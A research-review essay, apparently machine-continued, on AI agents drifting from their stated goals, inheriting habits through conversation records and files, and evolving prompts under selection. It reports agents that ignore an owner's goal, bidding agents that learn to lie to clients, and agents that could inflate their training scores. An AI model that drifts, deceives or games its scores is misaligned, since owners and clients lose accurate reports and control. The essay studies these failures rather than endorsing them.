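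Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, and all of them drifted from their goals to some extent. When the goal was profit and the system prompt merely stated it, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more emphatic prompt reduced the scores significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the conversation, which suggests that an agent's record of its own behaviour can weaken the influence of its instructions.

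Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the task on newer models, mostly from 2025. They also changed the score. The original added up investments over the whole run, while theirs describes the portfolio at one moment, so an agent that corrects its course can return to zero. If A is the money in stocks that suit the stated goal, M the money in stocks that suit the other goal, and B the total budget, then

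drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/B.

A fund with 80 per cent of its budget in the right stocks and 20 per cent in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Uninvested money counts as half drifted, so a fund that held only cash would score 0.5.

The newer models drifted from their goal much less than those of 2024. Over 30 simulated quarters, with a goal of profit and constant pressure to reduce emissions, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the others showed no drift or almost none.

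### Taking over from an agent that had drifted

Menon and colleagues then had each of the other models continue, for ten more quarters, the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. The system prompt still told the agent to maximise profits. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued the drift and generally increased it. In one run, Qwen described a renewable-energy stock as reinforcing "our commitment to sustainability", although its instructions were to ignore emissions completely.

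Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but not always well. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini were the only models that consistently kept to the goal.

In a second version, the system prompt told the agent to reduce emissions for the first 32 quarters and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the agent for those 32 quarters and the next ten, then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its drift to zero within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

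This failure to sell shows that a successor receives its predecessor's portfolio as well as its text. By the earlier test, the portfolio is closer to a beaver's dam than to an inheritance, and it raises the successor's drift score before the successor has done anything. To isolate the effect of the record, an experimenter could give a new model the same portfolio with a blank history. The portfolio can't explain all of the drift, though, because Qwen and Gemini made new purchases that increased theirs.

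Recovery was easier in a simulated hospital emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler choices helped. Recovery may also have been easier because an agent can re-sort a queue at once, whereas a trading agent has to decide to sell each inherited stock.

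All the successors in the main trading test inherited the same record, so the test shows that drift can pass from one agent to another but not how heritable it is. Estimating heritability would require many parents that had drifted by different amounts. Inserted records also have a limitation. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models often return to their own preferences when text inserted into their past replies contradicts those preferences.

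### When the instructions and the history disagree

GPT-4o-mini's successors had an exact copy of the goal statement, but some of them still departed from it because of the accompanying history. Menon and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the instructions while keeping the model and its history in place. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they edited the original system prompt to demand low emissions, without sending the agent any message about the change.

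The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most runs. In one of those runs, it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

Menon and colleagues tested whether the differences arise because some models give the system prompt more weight than others. They gave the agent a system prompt with instructions to seek profit and a user message with a request for low emissions, and applied no other pressure. The results matched those of the other tests poorly, for example in these four models.

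| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o-mini | After the prompt was reversed | When system prompt and user conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept the stated goal | Adopted the new goal | Followed the system prompt in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Took on the drift | Adopted the new goal | Followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Inconsistent | Kept the old goal | Followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Took on the drift | Kept the old goal | Usually followed the system prompt |

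Qwen usually obeyed the system prompt when it conflicted with a user's instructions, but not when it conflicted with the history in its context. An owner therefore can't use a test of instruction priority to predict whether a model will inherit drift.

The wording of the goal explained some of the drift. Menon and colleagues' prompt included a sentence telling the agent to apply the goal to its whole budget, including earlier investments that it could sell. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently after the takeover when the prompt included this sentence, but drifted without it. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse with it. Some apparent drift may therefore be uncertainty about what the owner wanted.

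A fault in OpenClaw created the opposite case, in which an agent kept its history but lost its instructions. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an agent called Paul that began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had supplied the persona when a session started but not when it resumed. Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault with the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. Without the persona in the system prompt, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, for example by treating a message to Paul as meant for somebody else. With the persona present on every turn, it failed in none of 20.

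Conversation history alone could sometimes sustain the persona. The agent never treated Paul as someone else in the 20 sessions where the turn before the loss was a rich conversation with a person, but it did so in all ten sessions where that turn was a single scheduled wake-up. Some agents only seemed to recover. After the user corrected them, 18 resumed normal conversation, but only one answered as Paul when the user asked who was talking. The rest identified themselves as Claude.

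That answer matches the identity that training gave the model, so it may have come from the weights. But the scaffold's own system prompt remained in place throughout, so text could also have contributed. Running the same test on another company's model in the same scaffold would help separate the two. OpenClaw has since made resending the persona on every turn the default.

### A rule that stays in the file

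A model's trained dispositions can also override text that reaches it in full. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put a rule in a coding agent's AGENTS.md file, which the scaffold loads into the system prompt. They then gave the agent 12 programming requests. In one test, the rule was to save time by not repeating a security check, but the code contained comments in favor of doing the check.

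GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in every run. The model hardly drifted when Saebo and colleagues reversed the rule and the comments, so that the file required the check and the comments argued for speed. The text had similar authority in both cases, so the difference probably reflects a preference for security that the model acquired in training. Given the same file and comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either version of the rule.

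Haiku departed from its rule in another test, where the rule required it to share personal data without anonymising it and the comments argued for privacy, so it was not simply more obedient than the other models. Grok drifted the other way and shared the data when its rule was to protect it. Given the same AGENTS.md, the three models would therefore depart from the stated goal under different pressures.

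A clause that agrees with a model's dispositions will influence behaviour more reliably than one that opposes them, so selection can act on it more effectively. Moving the files to another model could change which clauses have an advantage, even if the text stays the same.

### Habits that pass through the record

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the takeover test on models released in 2026, but related experiments have used them. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had agents shop, plan trips and search the web over several linked sessions, and changed the model partway through. They measured habits such as how many words an agent used in a product search or how often it mentioned checking its work. If v(X) is model X's usual value for a habit, v(Y) is model Y's, and v(X→Y) is Y's value after inheriting X's history, the shift is

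[v(X→Y) − v(Y)] / [v(X) − v(Y)].

A cross-fostering score of 0 means that Y behaves as it would with its own history, and 1 means that it behaves like X. For example, if X uses ten words per search and Y uses four, but Y uses seven after inheriting X's history, the score is 0.5.

The habits passed in both directions, though neither model was instructed to adopt them. After inheriting the history of Qwen3.5-4B, the larger Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the budget and checked its work in shopping tasks almost as rarely as the smaller model did. The smaller model did both more often after inheriting the larger one's history, and its success rate in shopping rose by about 35 points, where the gap between the two models had been nearly 50.

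Across all tasks and model pairs, the change in a model's success was closely correlated with how much better or worse its predecessor was than the model itself (r = 0.93). Part of this correlation arises because both quantities subtract the model's own usual score. The correlation was still 0.91 when Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which the earlier sessions had succeeded and failed in the same places, so a better starting position doesn't fully explain the effect.

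Summarising the history weakened the transfer of habits, which helped when a stronger model took over from a weaker one and hurt in the opposite case. When Qwen3.5-27B took over from the 4B model, its average score was 23.7 per cent with the full history and 29.9 per cent with summaries. When the smaller model took over from the larger, summaries reduced its score from 28.6 to 14.7 per cent. Summarising therefore risks losing an owner's instructions, but it can also make an agent less likely to pick up its predecessor's bad habits.

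*The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports a similar loss for Claude and GPT models. When a stronger model continued from a weaker one's full record, it recovered only 47 per cent of the difference in quality between the two Claude models, and 36 per cent for the GPT pair. The stronger model did better without the record. Inherited habits are therefore unlikely to be just a weakness of small open-weights models, although this doesn't show whether the newest models would inherit a drifted goal.

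In these cases, a successor resembles its predecessor because of the text it inherits, but the predecessor's weights shaped that text. If an owner moves an agent from model X to model Y, the records X wrote can keep affecting the agent for as long as Y reads them. The effect might fade as Y adds its own records, or it might last if Y has already begun to imitate X.

A new model that takes over from an old one doesn't receive the parts of the old model's computation that aren't in the text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that a model's internal record of a conversation is usable only with its own weights. In the paper's example, a model has written "His hunger" and its internal state already points to "rabbit" as a later word. A second model that takes over at this point receives the two words but not the preparation for "rabbit".

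### Reading another model's notes

An agent's notes may suit the model that wrote them better than they suit other models. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* by having two small open-weights models each write notes on 48 invented histories, then answer questions using each set of notes. When the models switched from their own notes to each other's, one model's accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points and the other's fell by 13.3.

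Goyal and Ray describe this as strong dependence on the model, but if notes mainly suited their own author, both models should have lost accuracy. A simpler explanation is that one model wrote better notes. Suppose that better writing is worth d points to either reader, and that reading someone else's notes costs m points. Then

d − m = 9.9 and −d − m = −13.3,

which gives d = 11.6 and m = 1.7. On this reckoning, the quality of the writing mattered about seven times as much as the mismatch between writer and reader. Goyal and Ray's planned test, which averaged the loss over both directions, likewise failed to show a penalty above its five-point threshold.

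The models could also store facts in a fixed format with a subject, a relation and a value, such as a project, its deadline and a date. With this format, changing the writer altered accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The format seems well suited to passing on an owner's deadlines and preferences, but a goal or a way of working would be harder to record in a form that leaves the writer so little choice.

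### The scaffold as a third factor

A comparison of weights and text can mislead if the scaffold changes too. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 attempts to fix software problems by agents built on 43 scaffolds. When the model stayed the same and the scaffold changed, every kind of action they measured differed substantially. The link between errors and success also varied, as runs with fewer errors were more successful in 47 combinations of model and scaffold but less successful in another 48.

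The scaffold can also affect how many tasks a model solves. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models, each with the same four scaffolds, on customer-service tasks for a shop. GPT-4o solved between 40 and 67 per cent of them, depending on the scaffold. Each combination of model and scaffold had only 15 tasks and one attempt at each, so the range corresponds to a difference of four tasks.

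The weights still affect an agent's behaviour in recognisable ways. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) drew on 345,667 records of agents at work and found stable traits that belonged to the model after accounting for differences in task and scaffold. An owner who moves an agent's files to a new model in a new scaffold should therefore expect both to change its behaviour, and would need to change them one at a time to tell their effects apart.

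### Training text into the weights

The experiments so far treat text and weights as separate channels, varying the text while holding the weights fixed. But a developer can also transfer what an agent's text carries into the weights by training a model on it. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes distillation, in which one model answers with a prompt in place and a second learns to give the same answers without it. The second model behaves as if it had the prompt, so deleting the prompt file doesn't change its behavior.

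*Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) applies a similar idea to stored facts. The system saves a new fact in an external memory, then trains the model to state it. It deletes the fact from the memory only if the model can answer questions about it without looking it up. A fact can therefore move from the text to the weights.

In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) had groups of small language models solve mathematics problems independently and check one another's answers. A solution entered a shared memory only if every other model accepted it, and the models also ranked accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity. After 1,024 accepted solutions had accumulated, each model trained on them and the cycle began again. The title refers to the idea that human culture works like a ratchet, because people keep improvements and build on them.

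The models improved by an average of 8.8 to 18.9 points across four tests. Zhuang then removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 54.8 |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without training on the solutions | 45.5 |
| Without checking by the other models | 37.8 |

Removing the training lowered the average score by 9.3 points, compared with 5.2 for removing the memory, so in this system the weights preserved more of the gain than the stored text did. Removing the checking did the most harm, leaving the models below their starting average of 41.5. Mathematics suits this method because answers are right or wrong. A persona or a goal would be harder for other models to check, and training on unchecked text could make its faults permanent.

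After training of this kind, a cross-fostering experiment can show where a trait is stored but not where it came from. Suppose an agent learns to check invoices twice and saves this as a note, and its owner then trains the note into the model and deletes the file. An experimenter who gives the model another agent's files will find that it still checks invoices twice. They will correctly conclude that the habit is in the weights, but they won't be able to tell that it came from a note. Finding that out would require training one copy of the model with the note and another without it.

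Further training also affects how agents inherit. One method that takes little compute leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Hu and colleagues give an example that uses adapters to absorb new knowledge. Agents that share a base model can have different adapters, so heritable differences between them can come from the adapters as well as from text. A copy that receives the files but not the adapter would lose anything the owner had trained into the adapter and deleted from the notes. In Zhuang's system, each model was also trained on solutions that others had written, so horizontal transmission extended to the weights.

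## Experiments that select among prompts and scaffolds

The simplest way to test whether selection can act on inherited text is to give every agent the same weights and set up the experiment so that some texts are copied more often than others.

### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues set up populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent had its own system prompt, which the model had produced by rewriting a two-sentence description of an arithmetic service. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and submitted an answer. They had no calculator and no memory of earlier rounds, and they never learned whether they were right or what the market paid for.

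Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the error market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but each token of output cost one unit. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and a new agent replaced it. To make the new agent's prompt, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked the model to rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The request allowed the model to add or remove sentences and constraints but did not mention the market.

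At the start, agents solved 37 per cent of the problems and used about 310 tokens on each, so the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either market and would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round. To break even, it needed to solve 80 per cent of the problems in the error market, or to use 100 tokens per problem in the token market.

The table gives averages over ten runs of each market, and of a third condition that replaced agents at random.

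| | Error market | Token market | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founders with surviving descendants, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest family in the last round | 47% | 93% | 32% |

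By the last round, the average agent in the error market was making a profit of 70 units. The average agent in the token market was still losing 60, so that population had probably not finished adapting, although a few new agents with long outputs could account for much of the loss.

Anyone can read the changes in the prompts. Late prompts in the error market included "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant" and "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, agents inherited lines such as "You are a silent calculator", "Silence is mandatory" and "You exist only to compute and submit".

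The experimenters' payment rules determined fitness, and only the system prompt varied between agents or passed from one to another. The result therefore shows that selection can change a population of agents through text alone. The experiment covered one model and one kind of problem, and followed a pilot in which Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the rewriting request, the population size and the number of rounds.

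### Rewriting without a market

In the third condition, the software deleted two agents each round regardless of performance and replaced them with rewritten copies of agents chosen at random. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. If rewriting had no effect, a change at least this large would occur in about 4 per cent of such experiments (p = 0.039). But Pilgrim and colleagues ran twelve tests, and correcting for the number of tests raises the p-value to 0.117, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They report no significant change, but accept that the model may be biased towards more elaborate prompts. Ten runs are too few to establish whether rewriting alone improves accuracy, though a rise of 29 points seems too large to dismiss.

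With this baseline taken into account, the token market had the larger effect on accuracy. Measured from the first round, accuracy rose by 57 points in the error market and fell by 27 in the token market, so fining errors seems to have had twice the effect. Compared with random replacement in the last round, however, accuracy was 27 points higher in the error market and 57 points lower in the token market. By this measure, selection in the token market had to overcome the model's own tendency to write prompts that improve accuracy.

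The random-replacement baseline is a better comparison for the token market than for the error market, which replaced fewer agents. By the last round, the average prompt was about 2.4 rewrites from its founder under random replacement, but about one rewrite from it in the error market. If every rewrite had the same effect, rewriting alone would have raised accuracy in the error market by about 11 points instead of 29, and more of the gain would have come from selection. A control with matching turnover would make this estimate unnecessary.

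Accuracy in each market differed from the control by a statistically significant amount, and the token market's lower token use was also significant. The error market's higher token use was not significant (p = 0.212), so selection may not have caused the longer answers there.

Random replacement also eliminated the descendants of about 13 of the 20 founders, so families can disappear by chance. In the token market, however, a single founder's descendants took over completely in eight of the ten runs. This never happened in the control, which replaced agents just as often.

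### A trait that nobody priced

The agents in the token market ended up wrong nine times in ten, even though no payment depended on accuracy. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use were closely correlated (r = 0.82), because the model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps. Prompts that discouraged writing saved money and spread, and the errors they caused spread with them. Biologists call characteristics that change together in this way correlated traits. In the Price equation, accuracy had a negative covariance with the number of copies.

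The correlation was almost as strong under random replacement (r = 0.78), so selection did not create it. It comes from the weights and from the lack of a calculator. A model that could do these sums without written steps might have evolved short, correct answers in the same market. The weights can therefore determine how behaviour changes when selection acts on text, even if every agent shares them.

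The collapse resembles reward hacking, in which a system earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. But these agents could not have been exploiting the payment rule, because neither they nor the model that rewrote their prompts knew it. An owner who repeatedly cloned the cheapest assistant without checking its work could produce the same decline.

This market charged only for output, so an agent could inherit a prompt of any length for free. Commercial providers generally charge for input as well. If the market had done so, every sentence that had no effect would have added a small cost, and selection would have tended to remove it.

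### A goal or a working style

It is safer to conclude that the markets selected a working style than a goal, although some of the evolved phrases read like goals. "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed" ranks one aim above another, and an agent could apply it to almost any job. But the agents only did arithmetic, where pursuing accuracy looks the same as writing out one's steps by habit. Every agent also submitted an answer in every round, so the markets never selected for doing the basic task.

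Testing the evolved prompts in new situations could show whether they give agents a goal or only a habit. If the agents received a calculator, one that pursues accuracy should stop multiplying by hand, while one with a habit of showing its work would probably keep writing out the steps. For the token market, the test could be a long job in which a short plan at the start saves thousands of tokens later. An agent that aims to save tokens should write the plan, but one that is merely terse would skip it.

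An experiment designed to select among goals would need founding prompts with different goals. Half might tell agents to put customers first and half to put the firm's profit first, with identical directions on how to work. The agents would decide whether to grant refunds, and the number of copies each left would depend on its decisions. If one goal became more common than it did in runs where agents were replaced at random, and agents with that goal still acted on it in unfamiliar situations, selection would have changed what the agents pursue.

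Nobody seems to have published quite this experiment, but Suzuki and Arita (2023) came close in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*. Each gene in their model was a written description of a personality. They used a language model to determine how someone with each personality would play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Personalities that earned more left more copies, and the language model mutated descriptions by making them slightly more cooperative or slightly more selfish. Cooperation evolved, although cooperative and selfish personalities repeatedly invaded each other's populations. A willingness to cooperate is closer to a goal than a habit of showing one's work is. But the experimenters had specified both directions of change, and behaviour in a single game doesn't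 show whether a description would govern an agent's other choices.

### Cooperation across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let agents write their own strategies for a game about giving in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Each of 12 agents starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair gives away as much as it likes, with the other receiving double that amount. The average agent would finish with 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, compared with 10 if nobody gave anything. Partners never meet again, so a donor can't expect repayment from the same agent. But the donor can see how much its partner gave in the previous round, so it can favour generous partners.

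After each game, the richest six agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own, and this repeats for ten generations. The experimenters select for wealth, but an agent's wealth also depends on how the others play. Strategies vary between agents, and each newcomer inherits from six parents, so unlike a cloned agent it can compare several versions before settling on its own.

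The outcome depended on the model's weights. Over five runs with each model, giving declined in every GPT-4o population and rose only slightly and unreliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose substantially in three of the five runs. Agents in those three runs gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their wealth in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs are weak evidence for a threshold.

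In another version of the experiment, donors could pay to reduce a partner's wealth. Claude agents did this in 0.06 per cent of encounters, and their populations generally became richer. Gemini agents did it in 14 per cent of encounters, and their populations became poorer. The effect of the added option therefore depended on the model.

Selection may not have caused the rise in cooperation. The agents knew the rules, the aim of the game and that only the best half would survive, so new agents could reason their way to a better strategy without selection. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. A mutation bias would produce this pattern, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule one out. There are also signs of selection, since survivors became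 more generous relative to eliminated agents in six generations of the Claude run, but in only two of the GPT-4o run.

Their experiment had no neutral control. Such a control would keep six agents at random each generation and give the newcomers the same instructions as before. If generosity rose just as quickly, rewriting would be enough to explain the increase.

The strategies became more complicated as well as more generous. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation has separate percentages for several past donations, a penalty for stingy partners and extra giving in the final 14 per cent of rounds. The rule about final rounds has no effect, because agents never know how many rounds remain. This rule resembles the comments in Hintze's self-copying programs, which offspring inherited although the computer never ran them.

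Every agent's stated goal throughout was to finish with as many units as possible. Only the way they pursued it changed, so this experiment doesn't show selection of a goal either.

### Deception after a single rewrite

An agent can also become more successful by revising its own instructions, without any competition between copies. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evolving Deception* with 50 invented contracts that tempted bidders to lie. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but needs $6,500. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o also audited the bidders by comparing their statements with their private details.

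After a session, the agent learned whether it had won, considered why, and rewrote its instructions, but it did this only once. No agent left more copies than another, so the process was guided variation without selection between agents. The client's choices were the measure of success, and the agent's own revised instructions carried over.

When the six models' instructions didn't mention deception, between 84 and 94 per cent of sessions contained at least one falsehood before the rewrite, and between 90 and 98 per cent did afterwards. The share of an agent's turns that contained a falsehood rose more, by 12 to 20 percentage points depending on the model. Win rates rose from at most 10 per cent to between 20 and 48 per cent.

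The longer format of the rewriting sessions may explain part of the change. Those sessions ran for five rounds, but the figures from before the rewrite are identical to those from a separate test in which each bidder made a single proposal. The early win rates are also puzzling, because both bidders usually lost in that test even though the client had instructions to name a winner. A better control would have agents rewrite their instructions after the same sessions without learning who had won.

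In a smaller test, agents advised to win honestly told falsehoods in fewer turns, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without this advice. The advised agents' original instructions still permitted deception, which may have weakened the advice.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that no rare alternative can spread once nearly everyone uses it. A single rewrite by individual agents can't establish that. Testing it would require a population of deceptive bidders, a few honest newcomers and a rule by which winning contracts leads to being copied. The result would probably also depend on the client. The client in this experiment could not check any claim and did not remember who had lied, so honest bidders could not benefit from a reputation.

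They did find that deceptive strategies transferred well. Gemini and Qwen agents that had been encouraged to deceive, and had developed a deceptive strategy in one scenario, won every contract in nine unfamiliar scenarios. If owners cloned the agents that won contracts, a strategy that works in many settings would have more opportunities to spread than one that works in a few.

### Prompts bred for a score

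Engineers also select prompts on purpose, usually to raise a score on a test they chose. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a system that evolves instructions for solving problems. Each member of its population normally contains two such instructions and a "mutation prompt", which tells a model how to rewrite them. The program picks two members at random, tests them on 100 training questions, and overwrites the lower-scoring one with a mutated copy of the higher-scoring one.

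The mutation prompt is inherited along with the instructions it helped produce, and the model sometimes rewrites it too. A way of rewriting can therefore spread if it tends to produce good instructions, so the mutation bias itself can evolve. But *SePO* (2026) notes in its account of Promptbreeder that a person wrote the instruction for changing mutation prompts and that it never evolves.

A winning prompt may make little sense to a human reader. On a set of school mathematics problems, Promptbreeder reached 83.9 per cent with a prompt that was essentially the word "SOLUTION". A competing system had reached 80.2 per cent with a prompt that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. Selection favours a text for its effect on a particular model, so an owner may not be able to tell from reading a successful file why it worked.

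More recent optimisers rely less on trial and error. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a model reads the record of a failed attempt, along with feedback such as a compiler's error messages, and revises the prompt to correct the fault. The revision joins the pool only if it beats its parent on the same small batch of tasks. The program is more likely to choose a prompt as the next parent if it holds the best score on many individual tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore have descendants if no other prompt does as well on some unusual task.

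In one example, a single line asking for a search query became a long set of instructions that included lessons from earlier attempts. One lesson is that if a document gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the next search should ask for the region. Passing on useful lessons learned this way is closer to culture than to genetics, although *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes prompts in evolutionary systems as "genes".

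The model's weights stayed fixed. Agrawal and colleagues compared the method with GRPO, which trains the weights by rewarding good answers. Across six tasks, evolving the prompts did 6 per cent better on average and needed as little as one thirty-fifth of the trial runs. At least when adapting a model to a narrow task, selection can therefore work faster on text than on weights.

Developers can also select for more than one trait. *MOAE* (2026) mentions AgentBreeder, which selects scaffolds for both capability and safety, and Skill-MOO, which weighs the performance of an agent's skills against their cost. A second score might have prevented the collapse in the token market, but such scores protect only the traits they measure. The unit of selection can vary too. According to *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026), C-Evolve evolves a group of prompts and takes a majority vote on their answers,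 so the success of one prompt depends on the others in its group.

### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents change their scaffolds as well as their prompts. Their system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose procedure for suggesting improvements was fixed. Each agent is a program with one part that does the task and another that edits the whole program, including itself. The language model it calls never changes. Every edited copy that runs goes into an archive with its scores. No agent is removed, so selection works only through differences in how many descendants each one leaves.

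A rule outside the agents' control chooses which of them reproduce. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is its score, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is the number of working offspring it already has. Suppose m is 0.6. A childless agent with a score of 0.6 has a weight of 0.5, and one with a score of 0.4 has a weight of 0.12. Once the better agent has four offspring, its weight falls to 0.1, and the weaker agent becomes slightly more likely to be chosen. The rule thus protects variety that would soon disappear if the best agent always reproduced.

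In one test, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers. The median score over five runs rose from 0 to 71 per cent after 100 rounds. Part of this gain is superficial, since the first agent scored zero only because it didn't give its answers in the required format. But the median stayed at zero when the part of the agent that makes edits was kept in its original form, and also when each new agent replaced the last instead of joining an archive.

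Besides good answers, the archive preserved a program for tracking performance and a persistent memory, both of which the agents invented and the first agent lacked. In one memory entry, an agent noted that generation 55 had been the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that generation 64 was better balanced. According to a later entry, an attempted correction had gone too far, and the agent was accepting 94 per cent of papers. The agent then planned its next version, aiming for 62 to 64 per cent accuracy.

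This target is a stated goal that one version of an agent wrote for another, but its purpose was still to raise the score that the experimenters had chosen. In the main experiments, the agents could not alter the evaluation, the tasks or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues also hid the final test from them, but acknowledge that agents could still find ways to inflate their training scores.

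To find out which part of the inheritance mattered, the researchers moved evolved agents to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds of editing, agents that inherited only the evolved editing part had improved by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, those that inherited only the evolved task part by 0.10, and those that inherited both by 0.63. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from inheriting a better way to make changes. The editing part can also consult the whole archive, so improvements may pass between unrelated lines as well as from parent to offspring.

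### A program as the genome

In all these systems, external software does the copying. Hintze's self-copying programs come closer to reproducing themselves. Each generation inherits only the program's text, including any mistakes, and builds new weights, so the weights are more like a body than a set of genes.

Hintze created a model that copied itself poorly and let a population of 100 compete. Each model could use 40 units of computing. The original kind used 15.6 on its own training and one on each offspring, which allowed 24 offspring. Only about 5.5 per cent of these were exact copies, or 1.3 per parent, and in some early generations fewer than a tenth of the population could reproduce. After 16 generations, two mutations had raised the rate of exact copying to 92 per cent. Each deleted a line break and disabled two settings, and together they made the models larger and quicker at learning.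 No score rewarded accuracy directly, but accurate copiers left more offspring that could reproduce.

The choice of fitness measure mattered greatly. In an earlier run, Hintze had selected parents by how few resources they used in training. A mutant that hardly trained took 99 of the 100 places as a parent in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. The token market had also favoured cheap agents that gave wrong answers, but its agents survived because the experimenters' software copied their prompts for them.

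Text that selection ignored gradually decayed. One program carried a short story in its comments, and over 300 steps the story lost its title, parts of words and about 40 per cent of its length. Another carried 100 facts, and after 300 steps its models could still answer questions about 84 of them. By contrast, a program selected for catching falling blocks in a simple game improved from 47.5 per cent to a perfect score in 107 steps. A goal in an agent's file would be just as vulnerable to decay if it had no effect on copying and every copy contained random errors.

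Hintze also tried passing on the weights directly, with small random changes. Average performance on the block game rose only from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent, and many populations died out. Twelve others stopped evolving because a mutation had turned the instruction for changing the weights into a comment, so every copy was exact. These results don't show that text always evolves better than weights, because the successful text program had been designed to vary mainly the part that played the game, whereas changes to the weights often damaged the ability to reproduce.

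In a final test, Qwen3-0.6B, a real but small language model, generated text to train a new model. After two billion tokens, which took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, most of the new model's attempts to write out the program worked, and many were exact. But on tests of knowledge and reasoning, it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Agents that share a hosted model avoid this loss.

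## Simulated societies in which agents leave text for one another

In the market and the giving game, new agents took their text from successful ones, so a prompt generally became common only if its carriers did well. When agents can read what unrelated agents have written, text also passes horizontally, between agents that are not copies of one another, and can spread even while its carriers do badly. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, compares such text to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another, sometimes across species, and that help spread antibiotic resistance.

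### A harmful note that spreads

Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents carry a note that makes them waste time recommending it. Each month, every agent looks at the files of one other agent, chosen at random. An agent that finds the note there for the first time has a 30 per cent chance of adopting it. Agents that carried the note all month got less work done, so the owners then shut down a fifth of them and replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors.

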